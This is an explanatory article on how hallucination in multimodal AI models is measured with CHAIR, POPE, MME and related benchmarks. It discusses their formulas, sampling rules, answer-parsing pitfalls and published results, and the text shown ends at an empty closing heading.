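# Measuring hallucination in multimodal models with POPE and MME, and the limits of a yes-or-no metric

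## Hallucinations about images and how they were first counted

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Given a photograph, it can write a caption, describe the scene at length or answer questions about it. Its answers are fluent, but some mention things that the photograph does not show, and researchers call these errors hallucinations. Two tests from 2023, POPE and MME, check for them with yes-or-no questions that a simple program can mark, and both are still widely used. POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), introduced by Li, Du and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the image. MME covers a wider range of subjects, including colours, counts and film posters. Li and colleagues designed POPE because they had trouble with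 an older measure, CHAIR, which checks a model's freely written captions for invented objects.

### What counts as a hallucination

Most multimodal models combine separately trained parts, as Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a connecting module converts these into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on both the image and the words already written.

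That second dependence can cause hallucinations. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied an earlier generation of captioning systems, one of which wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a picture with no fork in it. A model that predicted objects from the image alone proposed bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a model that predicted the next word from the text alone ranked "fork" first. The systems that hallucinated most tended to make this language-driven kind of error.

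Definitions of hallucination differ a little in breadth. *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counts text that contradicts the visual facts. *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also counts any claim that the input does not support. Calling a blue car red is a hallucination under both definitions, while saying that its driver is on the way to work is one only under the broader definition. The broader definition is more useful because photographs don't show everything, and models fill in much of what is missing. Omissions are a different failing. Bai and colleagues note that human judges mind them less than false statements, and research on hallucination mostly ignores them.

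The same survey illustrates the main kinds of error with one model's description of one picture. The description mentions benches, a fence and some clouds that are not in the picture, which are object hallucinations. It also calls the blossoms pink, which is an attribute hallucination because they are a different colour. Finally, it has people "standing around her, watching". This is a relation hallucination, because the people are in the picture but are not doing this.

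Attributes include material and shape as well as colour. Papers classify number differently. Bai and colleagues would treat a miscount of the people in that picture as an attribute error, as would *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), but *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) classifies number under objects. The rates of "object hallucination" reported in two papers may therefore cover slightly different errors.

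### MSCOCO and its 80 classes

Counting invented objects by machine requires a record of what each image contains. CHAIR, and later POPE, take that record from MSCOCO, a dataset of 328,000 photographs introduced in *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014). To find cluttered everyday scenes, Lin and colleagues searched Flickr for pairs of objects, such as "dog + car", because searches for a single object tend to return tidy portraits of it. The average image contains 7.7 labelled objects from 3.5 categories. Eight paid workers identified the categories present in each image, other workers traced the outline of every object, and people wrote five captions per image.

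The team chose 91 categories that a four-year-old would recognise, but the 2014 release has outlines for only 80. It left out hats, shoes and eyeglasses because there were too many to trace. Mirrors, windows, doors and street signs were too ambiguous, and blenders and hair brushes were too rare. Plates were too easy to confuse with bowls, and desks with dining tables. Sky, grass and streets were never candidates because they have no clear edges. A test that uses only the 80 classes cannot detect when a model invents a window or a hat.

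### CHAIR

Rohrbach and colleagues proposed CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in two versions, one per object and one per caption:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

A program splits the caption into words, makes them singular and uses a list of synonyms to map them to the 80 classes, so that "player" becomes "person". It does not count a hot dog as a dog. The list of objects present in the image combines the MSCOCO labels with the objects mentioned in the five human captions. Both sources are needed. For instance, MSCOCO has a class for dining tables, but people also write "table" for a coffee table, and with the labels alone the program would count that word as a hallucination.

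In one of their examples, a system captioned a photograph of a woman on the phone "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," but the photograph has no bench. One of the caption's three objects (person, cell phone, bench) is therefore invented, so CHAIRi is 1/3, or 0.33, and CHAIRs is 1/1, or 1.00. A second system wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and scored 0 on both. Together, the two captions contain five object mentions, one of them invented, which gives a CHAIRi of 0.20 and a CHAIRs of 0.50.

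CIDEr, a standard score for how closely a caption resembles human ones, had given a higher score to the caption with the bench, 0.87 to 0.54, which was the argument for a new measure. Depending on the system, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions in the main 2018 test contained an invented object. Rohrbach and colleagues also asked people to rate captions of 500 images. Adding CHAIRi to METEOR, another standard score, raised its correlation with those ratings from 0.269 to 0.304, a small improvement.

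CHAIR misses many hallucinations because it checks only for objects in 80 classes. In the description with the pink blossoms, it would catch the benches, because "bench" is one of those classes, but nothing else. Fences and clouds are not on the list, and colours and relations are not objects. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) raises the same objection to every measure that works by matching object words.

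The matching fails in the other direction too. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues at Princeton (2026) found that CHAIR counted the colour orange as a hallucinated fruit so often that they removed the word from their main analysis. They also point out that if a model calls an empty park a great place for people to spend an afternoon, CHAIR marks "people" as a hallucination. And if a model describes two people where there is one, CHAIR records no error, because the class "person" is present.

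### Why the scores moved with the prompt

In 2018 captions averaged about nine words, and Rohrbach and colleagues saw no obvious link between a system's caption length and its hallucination rate. The multimodal models of 2023 wrote much longer ones. Li and colleagues ran five of them on 2,000 MSCOCO images with two prompts, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". The table lists the results in that order, with CHAIR scores in percent.

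| Model | Per object (CHAIRi) | Per caption (CHAIRs) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 10.5 → 18.8 | 32.7 → 62.7 | 64.3 → 90.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 14.8 → 30.2 | 25.4 → 76.8 | 35.8 → 98.5 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.1 → 18.2 | 15.0 → 36.2 | 11.6 → 45.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.7 → 9.2 | 9.5 → 31.5 | 24.7 → 116.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.6 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 3.4 | 8.5 → 7.5 |

LLaVA's per-object score rose from 10.5 on the first prompt to 18.8 on the second, although most people would take the two prompts to mean nearly the same thing. LLaVA also went from doing slightly better than MultiModal-GPT to doing slightly worse. Two further wordings gave LLaVA 11.6 and 14.6.

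Li and colleagues conclude that CHAIR is unstable, which is a little harsh, since the metric may have counted correctly both times. The models wrote longer texts on the second prompt, apparently with more false claims in them. A CHAIR score therefore describes a model together with a prompt, not a fixed property of the model, and comparisons across papers that used different prompts are nearly useless.

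Caption length explains much of the change in scores. The per-caption score rises with length largely because longer captions mention more objects. Suppose each object a model mentions has a probability p of being invented, independently of the others. A caption with n objects then contains at least one invented object with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10%, that probability is 27% for three objects and 57% for eight, even though the model is equally reliable about each object.

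Under that assumption, the per-object score would have stayed the same, but it changed, probably because the risk of inventing an object grows as a text goes on. Chen and colleagues at Princeton tried to detect invented objects using only their position in the description. Given one invented and one real object, guessing that the later one was invented was right about 80% of the time, averaged over six models. InstructBLIP fits this account, since its captions stayed at about eight words and its scores hardly changed. MiniGPT-4 fits less well. Its texts became almost five times as long, but its per-object score rose only from 6.7 to 9.2, so length is probably not the only factor.

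A model can also improve its CHAIR score by naming no objects, as *OVFact* (2025) points out. Researchers who still use CHAIR can guard against this by reporting other measures alongside it. For example, *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026), which runs CHAIR on 500 MSCOCO images, also reports the average caption length and the share of objects in the images that the captions mention.

### Scoring yes-or-no answers

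Li and colleagues asked the model whether an object is in the image instead of checking its captions. This avoids having to parse the captions or account for their length. The scores come from a confusion matrix, a table that sorts the answers by whether the object is present and whether the model said it was. Here is an invented example with 20 questions, ten about objects that are present and ten about objects that are absent.

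| | Model says yes | Model says no |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 9 true positives (TP) | 1 false negative (FN) |
| Object absent | 4 false positives (FP) | 6 true negatives (TN) |

All the usual measures are ratios of these four numbers.

| Measure | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all questions | 15/20 = 75% |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 9/13 = 69% |
| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 9/10 = 90% |
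| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 78% |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 4/10 = 40% |
| Yes ratio | (TP + FP) ÷ all questions | 13/20 = 65% |

The false positive rate comes closest to what people mean by object hallucination. The model said yes to four in ten of the objects that were absent. In the single false negative, it missed an object rather than inventing one, but this error lowers accuracy just as much as a false positive does.

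Precision also reacts to false positives, but it depends on the mix of questions. If we ask the same model about 40 absent objects instead of ten, it gives 16 false positives and its precision falls from 69% to 36%, while its false positive rate is still 40%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, has the same weakness. It also leaves out true negatives, so a model gets no direct credit for correctly denying that something is there.

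The yes ratio measures how often a model answers yes, whether or not the answers are correct. When half the objects are present, a model without errors answers yes half the time, so a yes ratio of 65% suggests a bias towards yes. With that even split, the yes ratio is also the average of recall and the false positive rate (here 90% and 40%), so readers can calculate the false positive rate from published tables that omit it.

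Here "positive" means "yes, the object is present". This can confuse readers, because papers on detecting hallucinations often use "positive" for a hallucinated claim instead. Yang and colleagues, for example, report one precision for claims that their system flags as hallucinated and another for claims that it accepts as sound.

### Three meanings of "binary"

Li and colleagues describe POPE as a binary classification task, meaning that the model must answer yes or no. "Binary" can also describe the verdict, when the marker can only call each item hallucinated or not hallucinated, or the weights, when every error adds the same amount to the score.

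CHAIR lets the model write freely but gives each object it mentions a binary label. *MetaToken* (2024) describes CHAIR this way and encodes the labels as 0 for true and 1 for hallucinated. CHAIR also weights all invented objects equally, so an invented fork on a dinner table adds as much to the count as an invented car on an empty road. The per-caption version is even coarser, because it counts a caption with five invented objects the same as a caption with one.

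Newer free-form tests can share these traits. Yang and colleagues split a model's description of an image into separate claims, 4.2 on average, and label each one as hallucinated or not. Under their formal definition, the whole description scores 1 if any claim lacks support and 0 otherwise, so a description with one false detail gets the same score as one that is false throughout.

Letting a model write freely does not by itself make a test less binary. Pang and colleagues object that hallucinations "are not equally problematic", but this is an objection to equal weights, and it applies to CHAIR as much as to POPE. A test could also weight errors by severity without using free text, by keeping POPE's questions word for word and deducting more for an invented car than for an invented fork.

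## How POPE tests for invented objects

POPE's difficulty depends mostly on which absent objects it asks about. Few models will report a zebra in a photograph of a kitchen, but many will report a plausible object that isn't there, such as a fork on the table.

### Building the questions

Li and colleagues randomly picked 500 images from the MSCOCO validation set, each with more than three labelled objects. For each image, they wrote six questions of the form "Is there a ... in the image?", three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The correct answer is therefore "yes" for exactly half of the 3,000 questions.

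POPE has three versions of its question set, which differ in how they choose the absent objects. Random sampling picks three classes at random from those the image lacks. Popular sampling picks the three absent classes that are most frequent in the whole dataset. Adversarial sampling picks the three absent classes that most often appear alongside the objects in the image.

Take an invented photograph with labels for a person, a dining table, a pizza and a cup. Suppose that the most frequent classes in the dataset are, in order, person, chair, car, dining table, cup and bottle. Popular sampling skips the three that are in the photograph and asks about a chair, a car and a bottle. Suppose also that the classes that most often accompany these four objects are chair, fork and knife. The three sets then look like this:

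| Sampling | Present objects (answer "yes") | Absent objects (answer "no") |
|---|---|---|
| Random | person, pizza, cup | zebra, surfboard, toothbrush |
| Popular | person, pizza, cup | chair, car, bottle |
| Adversarial | person, pizza, cup | chair, fork, knife |

The chair is in both the popular and adversarial sets because very common objects appear alongside almost everything else. The two sampling methods can therefore produce some of the same questions.

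### Which objects models invent

The sampling rules come from a study of free captions. Li and colleagues had four models (all of their five except InstructBLIP) describe MSCOCO images, and they listed the objects that the models invented. For each image they calculated what share of the invented objects belonged to the ten most frequent MSCOCO classes, and then averaged over the images:

hit ratio at 10 = average over images of (invented objects in the top ten classes ÷ all invented objects)

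If a caption invents a chair, a car, a fork and a vase, and only the chair and the car are in the top ten, that image contributes 2/4, or 0.5, to the average. The models' averages ranged from 0.42 for MultiModal-GPT to 0.55 for mPLUG-Owl, so about half of the invented objects came from ten classes. If models invented all 80 classes equally often, the figure would be about 0.125.

They repeated the calculation for images containing a dining table, this time using the ten classes that most often appear with dining tables. The ratios were higher, from 0.56 to 0.66. For chairs, the ratios were 0.52 to 0.59, and for cars, 0.60 to 0.76.

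The proposed explanation is the training data. Developers had used MSCOCO to build most of the datasets that teach these models to follow instructions about images. A small number of classes make up much of MSCOCO's labels, and a model trained on this data could learn to expect a chair wherever there is a table. The results fit this explanation, but Li and colleagues did not train a model on differently balanced data to see if the objects it invented changed. The results also can't separate the effect of how common an object is from the effect of how often it appears with other objects in the image, since the ten objects that most often appear with a dining table probably include several of the ten most common classes overall.

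### The 2023 results

Li and colleagues chose F1 as POPE's main score. They ran the five models on all three sets, with these results:

| Model | F1, random | F1, popular | F1, adversarial | Yes ratio, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 89.3 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 69% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 71.4 | 67% |
| LLaVA | 68.7 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 99% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 68.1 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 99% |
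| MultiModal-GPT | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 100% |

The bottom three models answered "yes" to more than 95% of the questions in every set, so the sampling rule made almost no difference to their results. Their scores are close to the 66.7 that a model would get by always answering "yes".

InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, had an F1 score 11 points lower on the adversarial set than on the random set, but this understates how much more often it said yes to absent objects. It recognised about 94% of the present objects in each set, so nearly all of the drop came from the absent ones. Its false positive rate, calculated from the published recall and yes ratio, rose from 16% on the random set to 31% on the popular set and 45% on the adversarial set, where the absent objects suited the scene.

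The paper's definitions of precision and recall may confuse readers. Li and colleagues write that the two measures reflect how often a model correctly answers the questions whose answers are "Yes" and "No" respectively. The published numbers instead follow the standard definitions, under which neither measure is the share of "no" questions that a model gets right. For example, LLaVA's recall on the random set is 99.8%, which would be impossible if recall measured success on the "no" questions, since LLaVA hardly ever said no.

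### Does the wording of the question matter?

Because CHAIR scores had varied so much with the prompt, Li and colleagues tested POPE with four wordings of its question. LLaVA's F1 was 68.65 with "Is there", 66.83 with "Does the image contain", 66.67 with "Have you noticed" and 67.58 with "Can you see". The standard deviation of these scores is 0.78, compared with 3.22 for LLaVA's CHAIR scores with four caption prompts.

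LLaVA was a poor choice of model for this comparison because it says yes to nearly every question. Such a model will have an F1 close to 66.7 however the question is worded, and one of the four scores is exactly 66.7. The check shows that LLaVA kept saying yes when the question was rephrased, but it is weak evidence of how rephrasing would affect the F1 of a model with more balanced answers. InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4 would have made a much better test.

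Pham and Schott (2024) offer some indirect support in *H-POPE*. They asked three models their questions both one at a time and in sequence within a single chat, where earlier wrong answers could have influenced later ones, and got similar results. This comparison varied the context but not the wording, so it covers a different kind of instability.

### Do the answers match the captions?

A model might say yes or no without much regard to what it would write if left to itself. To check this, Li and colleagues compared POPE answers with captions for InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, the two models that did not say yes to nearly everything. InstructBLIP said no to 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 said no to 1,445, of which five did. In the other direction, InstructBLIP said yes to all 664 objects that its captions mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 to 961 of 1,034. (That leaves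 73 objects that MiniGPT-4 mentioned and did not confirm, although it denied only five of them. Perhaps the other answers contained no clear yes or no.)

The two models seldom named an object in a caption if they had answered "no" when asked whether it was present. Such contradictions were unlikely anyway, at least for InstructBLIP, because its captions were about eight words long and could name only two or three objects each. Most of the objects for which it answered "no" were also missing from the image, so there was no reason to expect them in a caption.

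POPE's value as a test of hallucination depends largely on whether a model that wrongly accepts an object, such as a fork, would also put that object into a description. Li and colleagues do not report this, but their other results suggest that it often would not. InstructBLIP accepted 45% of the absent objects in the adversarial set, while only about 2.6% of the objects in its own captions were invented. The two figures have different denominators and come from different samples of images, so they aren't directly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that POPE mostly measures how readily a model accepts a false suggestion, rather than how often it invents objects in its own descriptions.

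### How a program reads "yes" and "no"

POPE's one-word answers seem easy to mark, which is one of its selling points. Answers without a clear yes or no are rare. In Pham and Schott's tests, LLaVA gave no clear answer 58 times and mPLUG-Owl 417 times in 91,912 questions.

The marking can still go badly wrong. Some evaluation code uses the model's internal scores for the next token (a word or piece of a word from the model's fixed vocabulary) instead of the written answer. The vocabulary has separate entries for "yes", "Yes" and versions of each with a space in front. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found that one such method compares the scores for lower-case "yes" and "no" without a space. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a later and very widely tested version of LLaVA, never produced either of those entries in 9,000 questions because it always used the capitalised versions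 with a space in front.

The faulty method compares two candidate answers that the model did not choose. On the adversarial set, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "No" 1,644 times, and this comparison changed 924 of those answers to "yes", giving an F1 of 76.1. When Jayakumar and Thilak included all eight common spellings of yes and no, the same answers scored 82.2.

Taking the answer from the model's written text is safer but can also fail. In one run with InstructBLIP, the text did not begin with the answer, and searching for the first "yes" or "no" gave 66.7 on all three sets, the score a model would get by always answering yes. Reading the right tokens gave scores between 81.8 and 88.2.

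A difference of six points matters because many papers propose a method for reducing hallucination and report how much it raises LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score. Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six of them. The reported adversarial F1 of the model without any added method ranged from 73.5 to 82.1, and five of the six papers reported improvements smaller than six points. None of the papers states how it read the answers. The faulty method of reading answers may not explain any of the spread, since prompts and numerical precision could also differ, and an improvement is still meaningful if a paper measured both of its scores in the same way. Comparing scores across papers is much riskier. POPE may well be steadier than CHAIR across prompts, but only if everyone marks the answers the same way.

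### Extending POPE to other images

Most photo collections don't list the objects in each image, so Li and colleagues generated lists with SEEM, a tool that automatically outlines and names objects. They used these lists to build further question sets from A-OKVQA and GQA, two datasets of questions about photographs. The full benchmark, as *Mask What Matters* (2026) and other recent papers describe it, has 27,000 questions, with 3,000 for each combination of three image sources and three sampling rules.

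Li and colleagues also labeled MSCOCO images with SEEM to see if automatic labels could replace human ones. The ranking stayed the same, with InstructBLIP ahead of MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA last, but the scores fell. MiniGPT-4's adversarial F1 dropped from 71.4 to 62.7. InstructBLIP's false positive rate on the adversarial set, again calculated from its recall and yes ratio, rose from 45% to 71%. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores to SEEM's finer categories, which make the questions harder. That may be right, but scores would also fall if SEEM missed objects, because correct "yes" answers would then count as errors.

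The choice of images still matters for newer models. *Vision-Language Introspection* (2026) includes results for Qwen3-VL, a recent family of models from Alibaba, combined with OPERA, a method intended to reduce hallucination. Accuracy was 90.9% on MSCOCO, 86.9% on A-OKVQA and 83.5% on GQA. A POPE score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the image source, because the gap between sources is larger than the gap between many models.

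Li and colleagues also used the A-OKVQA and GQA versions to compare POPE with ordinary question answering on the same images. On A-OKVQA, MiniGPT-4 scored higher than LLaVA on POPE's random set (72.5 to 66.6) but lower on the dataset's own questions (38.7 to 50.5). A model that is better at rejecting absent objects can evidently still be worse at answering questions about what is there. Li and colleagues suggest that LLaVA answered those questions better because it had trained on complex questions about images, whereas MiniGPT-4 had trained only on captions.

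### Questions about attributes

POPE's questions cover only whether objects are present, so a model that describes blue cars as red loses no points. Later benchmarks kept the yes-or-no format but covered more than object presence. One of them, AMBER, has both free-text and yes-or-no parts, according to *Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026). *PatchGate* (2026) contrasts AMBER's yes-or-no part with POPE, which has questions about both present and absent objects. Including both is useful because a model that always answers no would do very well on questions about absent objects alone.

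H-POPE, Pham and Schott's direct extension of POPE, adds questions about colour, material and shape. Each image comes with two questions about objects and four about attributes, such as whether a fence is wooden. The false attributes come from POPE's three sampling rules and a fourth that takes an attribute from something else in the image. For instance, if the photograph shows a green tree and a road sign of another colour, the question is whether the road sign is green. To answer correctly, a model has to connect the colour with the right object, not just detect green somewhere in the picture.

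Two of the three models did worse on questions about attributes than on questions about objects. With random sampling, InstructBLIP answered 85.8% of the object questions correctly and 72.2% of the attribute questions. LLaVA scored 80.9% and 66.6%. mPLUG-Owl did slightly better on attributes (57.2%) than on objects (53.8%), but mainly because it answered yes to 93% of the object questions. The best accuracy on all questions together was 76.8%.

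Pham and Schott's results only partly support their conclusion that the sampling rule with borrowed attributes is the hardest for every model. Across all questions, it gave the lowest accuracy only for InstructBLIP, while LLaVA did marginally worse with ordinary adversarial sampling and mPLUG-Owl with random sampling. Popular attributes were also easier than random ones for LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found for objects, so a sampling rule that produces hard questions about objects won't necessarily do so for attributes.

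One of their examples also shows a problem with extending the format. LLaVA-style models answer in sentences, and when asked whether a fence was iron, one replied that it was not and that the fence was made of metal. The labels listed the fence as both iron and metal, so the answer counted as wrong. Yes-or-no scoring could not reflect that the model had described the fence correctly, though less specifically than the labels did.

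### Questions about look-alikes

A newer benchmark, *PVFH-Bench*, makes the absent objects harder to rule out by choosing ones that resemble something in the image. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) took 258 MSCOCO images and had a multimodal model pick a visible object and an absent one that people could mistake it for at a glance, such as a newspaper and a magazine. People checked 114 of the absent objects and found that 113 were labelled correctly. On average, ten recent models recognised 97.4% of the visible objects and correctly identified 77.8% of the look-alikes as absent.

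Wang and colleagues set these figures beside POPE scores for two versions of Qwen3-VL. The version with 8 billion parameters scores 88.8% on POPE and 80.6% on look-alikes, and the one with 32 billion scores 89.1% and 74.0%. The two scores aren't quite comparable as measures of difficulty, because "no" is the right answer to every look-alike question but to only half of POPE's. Averaging each model's accuracy on look-alikes with its accuracy on visible objects, to match POPE's even split, gives 89.5% for the smaller version, which is no worse than its POPE score, and 85.9% for the larger one.

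Their more troubling result concerns questions that take the absent object for granted. They asked whether the magazine was mainly in the upper or lower half of the image, rather than whether there was a magazine. A language model marked an answer correct if it rejected the premise. Average accuracy fell from 72.8% when the absent object did not look like anything in the image to 43.5% when it did. Both versions of Qwen3-VL scored 58.1%.

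For models that reason at length before answering, more than two thirds of these errors involved a look-alike that the same model had correctly said was absent when asked directly. A model can say there is no magazine and then, when asked a different question, say where the magazine is. POPE would record only the first answer and count it as correct. This limits how much one can conclude from the agreement Li and colleagues found between answers and captions, since a caption prompt does not presuppose any particular object.

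### Where scores stand in 2026

Researchers still report POPE scores for new models, and those scores are now close together. In *How Many Visual Tokens Do Multimodal Language Models Need?* (2026), the smallest Qwen3-VL model, with 2 billion parameters, answered 87.3% of the questions correctly, and the largest, with 235 billion, answered 90.5% correctly. Two sizes of InternVL3.5, another recent family, scored 88.5% and 90.0%. In 2023, InstructBLIP averaged 81.5% over the three MSCOCO sets.

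A hundredfold increase in size thus raised the POPE score by about three points. On AI2D, which asks questions about diagrams, the same two Qwen3-VL models scored 74.3% and 88.5%. The paper mainly studies how much of an image can be discarded before the language model processes it, and its results also suggest that POPE requires only modest visual ability. When its method discarded four fifths of the image data, keeping the parts most relevant to the question, the smallest model lost only 0.4 points on POPE but almost nine on AI2D.

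*To See or To Please* (2026) describes POPE as saturated, meaning its scores are too close together to tell good models apart. The paper tests nine models on 600 POPE questions each, and seven answered more than 85% correctly, but the averages hide large differences. It gives accuracy and the yes ratio for each set. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, the false positive rate is the yes ratio minus the accuracy plus 50 points. The last two columns below were calculated this way.

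| Model | Accuracy, all sets | F1, adversarial | Absent objects accepted, random → adversarial | Present objects denied, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.5% | 85.0 | 1% → 15% | 15% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 88.0% | 84.3 | 2% → 18% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.0% | 81.8 | 0% → 20% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.8% | 84.8 | 0% → 2% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.3% | 84.1 | 0% → 2% | 26% |
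| Llama-3.2-11B | 86.3% | 82.7 | 11% → 32% | 7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 85.2% | 81.7 | 2% → 10% | 24% |
| Molmo2-4B | 83.7% | 80.8 | 15% → 40% | 5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 79.5% | 77.0 | 22% → 47% | 8% |

Each percentage in the last two columns is based on only 100 questions, so a rate of 15% could easily be off by seven points. Even so, random sampling no longer tests the best of these models for hallucination. Three of them accepted no absent objects on that set, and all their errors there were failures to confirm an object the labels list as present. Adversarial sampling still reveals hallucination, and Pixtral-12B accepted about as many absent objects as InstructBLIP did in 2023.

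The table also shows that F1 is a poor measure of how often a model invents objects. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Qwen3-VL-8B have almost the same adversarial F1, 84.8 and 85.0, yet the first accepted 2% of the absent objects and the second 15%. The first model's F1 is no higher because it also answered "no" for a quarter of the objects that were present. Gains on POPE can also come mostly from recognising more of the objects that are present, as they do in *PatchGate*, which presents a method for reducing hallucination. *PatchGate* reports that the method improved LLaVA-1.5-7B's recall by 19% to 22%, depending on the set, but its precision by only 1% to 3%.

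A model with a low false positive rate on POPE may still invent content on other tests. *To See or To Please* also gave the nine models 1,000 questions of several kinds, together with a completely black image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had accepted only 2% of the adversarial objects, invented content in 46% of its answers. Qwen3-VL-32B did so in 1%, although it had accepted ten times as many absent objects on POPE. A black image is an extreme case that few users will send, but it reverses the order of these two models on POPE's adversarial set.

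## How MME scores paired yes-or-no questions

Unlike POPE, MME can detect when a model miscounts people or misstates which side of the road a car is on. But it is a general test of ability, and hallucination is only one of the things it can reveal. *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides the test into 14 subtasks, ten for perception and four for what the paper calls cognition, meaning reasoning about what the image shows.

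| Group | Subtasks, with number of images |
|---|---|
| Perception: basic | existence (30), count (30), position (30), colour (30) |
| Perception: recognition | film posters (147), celebrities (170), scenes (200), landmarks (200), artworks (200) |
| Perception: reading text | OCR (20) |
| Cognition | commonsense reasoning (70), arithmetic (20), translation from Chinese (20), computer code (20) |

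Each image comes with two questions, one whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no". For a photo of a down jacket, the questions are whether the jacket is suitable for cold weather and whether it is suitable for hot weather. Fu and colleagues wrote all the questions by hand because models may have trained on the questions in public datasets. The images for the four basic subtasks come from MSCOCO, so a model may have trained on those images but not on the questions. Every question ends with "Please answer yes or no." The team also tried multiple choice, but found it might be too complicated for 2023 models to follow.

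A wrong answer on MME is not necessarily a hallucination. A model may fail to name an actor because it lacks the information to identify the face. Fu and colleagues list four common causes of error: failing to follow the instruction, misperceiving the image, reasoning badly and object hallucination. In one of their examples, a model wrote that the pictured place was not an office but still answered "yes" when asked if it was one.

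### Accuracy, accuracy+ and the subtask score

For each subtask, MME adds ordinary accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, to a stricter percentage called accuracy+:

accuracy+ = images with both questions answered correctly ÷ all images

score = accuracy + accuracy+ (maximum 200)

The maximum is therefore 2,000 for perception and 800 for cognition. Random guessing would average 50% accuracy and 25% accuracy+, for a score of 75 on each subtask.

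In a subtask with 30 images, each image adds 6.67 points to the score if both answers are right, 1.67 if one is right and nothing if both are wrong. The first mistake on an image therefore lowers the score by 5 points, but a second lowers it by only 1.67. If two models make the same number of mistakes, the one whose mistakes fall on fewer images gets the higher score.

Accuracy and accuracy+ together can show how a model went wrong. On the count subtask, mPLUG-Owl scored 50% on accuracy and 0% on accuracy+. It answered 30 of the 60 questions correctly but never both questions about the same image, so it got exactly one right for each of the 30 images. A model that gives the same answer to both questions would get these scores, and Fu and colleagues attribute such results to models that constantly answer "yes".

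GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model that took images, scored zero on the celebrity subtask, with none of its 340 questions marked right. Poor recognition can't explain this, since guessing would get about half of them right. Fu and colleagues confirm that GPT-4V refused to answer questions about individuals, and they mark a reply as wrong unless it begins with "yes" or "no". GPT-4V came tenth of 30 models on perception, with 1,409 points. If it had matched LLaVA's 153 points on celebrities, it would have come third. MiniGPT-4 also has 0% accuracy on one subtask, translation. Fu and colleagues don't explain this, but the most likely reason is that its replies did not begin with "yes" or "no".

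### Four subtasks as a hallucination test

Papers on hallucination usually report only the MME scores for existence, count, position and colour, which give a total out of 800. The earliest to do so seems to be *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, October 2023), which introduced a method that checks a model's answer with separate vision tools and then has a language model correct it. Chaoyou Fu, the lead author of MME, also worked on *Woodpecker*. The team already used POPE but wanted to measure errors about attributes as well. They chose existence and count to represent hallucinations about objects, and position and colour for those about attributes.

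The subset is still in use. *RVSD* (2026) groups the four subtasks the same way and adds up their scores, and *RSHallu* (2026) calls the subset widely used. *Beyond Attention Imbalance* (2026) uses the same four subtasks but credits the protocol to two other papers, one of them also from 2023. The grouping is debatable because position questions ask, for example, whether a car is to the left of a fire hydrant, which *RelCheck* (Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos, 2026) treats as a relation between objects rather than an attribute of one.

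Fu and colleagues did not publish totals for the subset, but their 2023 tables contain the four scores. Here are the totals for eight of their 30 models:

| Model | Existence | Count | Position | Colour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 190.0 | 155.0 | 153.3 | 180.0 | 678.3 |
| SPHINX | 195.0 | 160.0 | 153.3 | 160.0 | 668.3 |
| LLaVA | 185.0 | 155.0 | 133.3 | 170.0 | 643.3 |
| GPT-4V | 190.0 | 160.0 | 95.0 | 150.0 | 595.0 |
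| InstructBLIP | 185.0 | 143.3 | 66.7 | 153.3 | 548.3 |
| Otter | 195.0 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 113.3 | 483.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 120.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 275.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 68.3 | 55.0 | 43.3 | 75.0 | 241.7 |
| Random guessing, on average | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 300.0 |

Questions about the position of objects account for most of the difference between the better models. Lion's total is 130 points higher than InstructBLIP's, and 87 of those points come from position. On existence, the subtask closest to POPE, the two differ by only 5 points. The total is therefore a questionable measure of hallucination, because a model that confuses left and right will lose points just like one that makes things up.

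MME's total score also doesn't show whether a model invented objects or missed them. Readers can work out the false positive rate from POPE's published tables, but not from MME's accuracy and accuracy+.

### What a gain of a few points means

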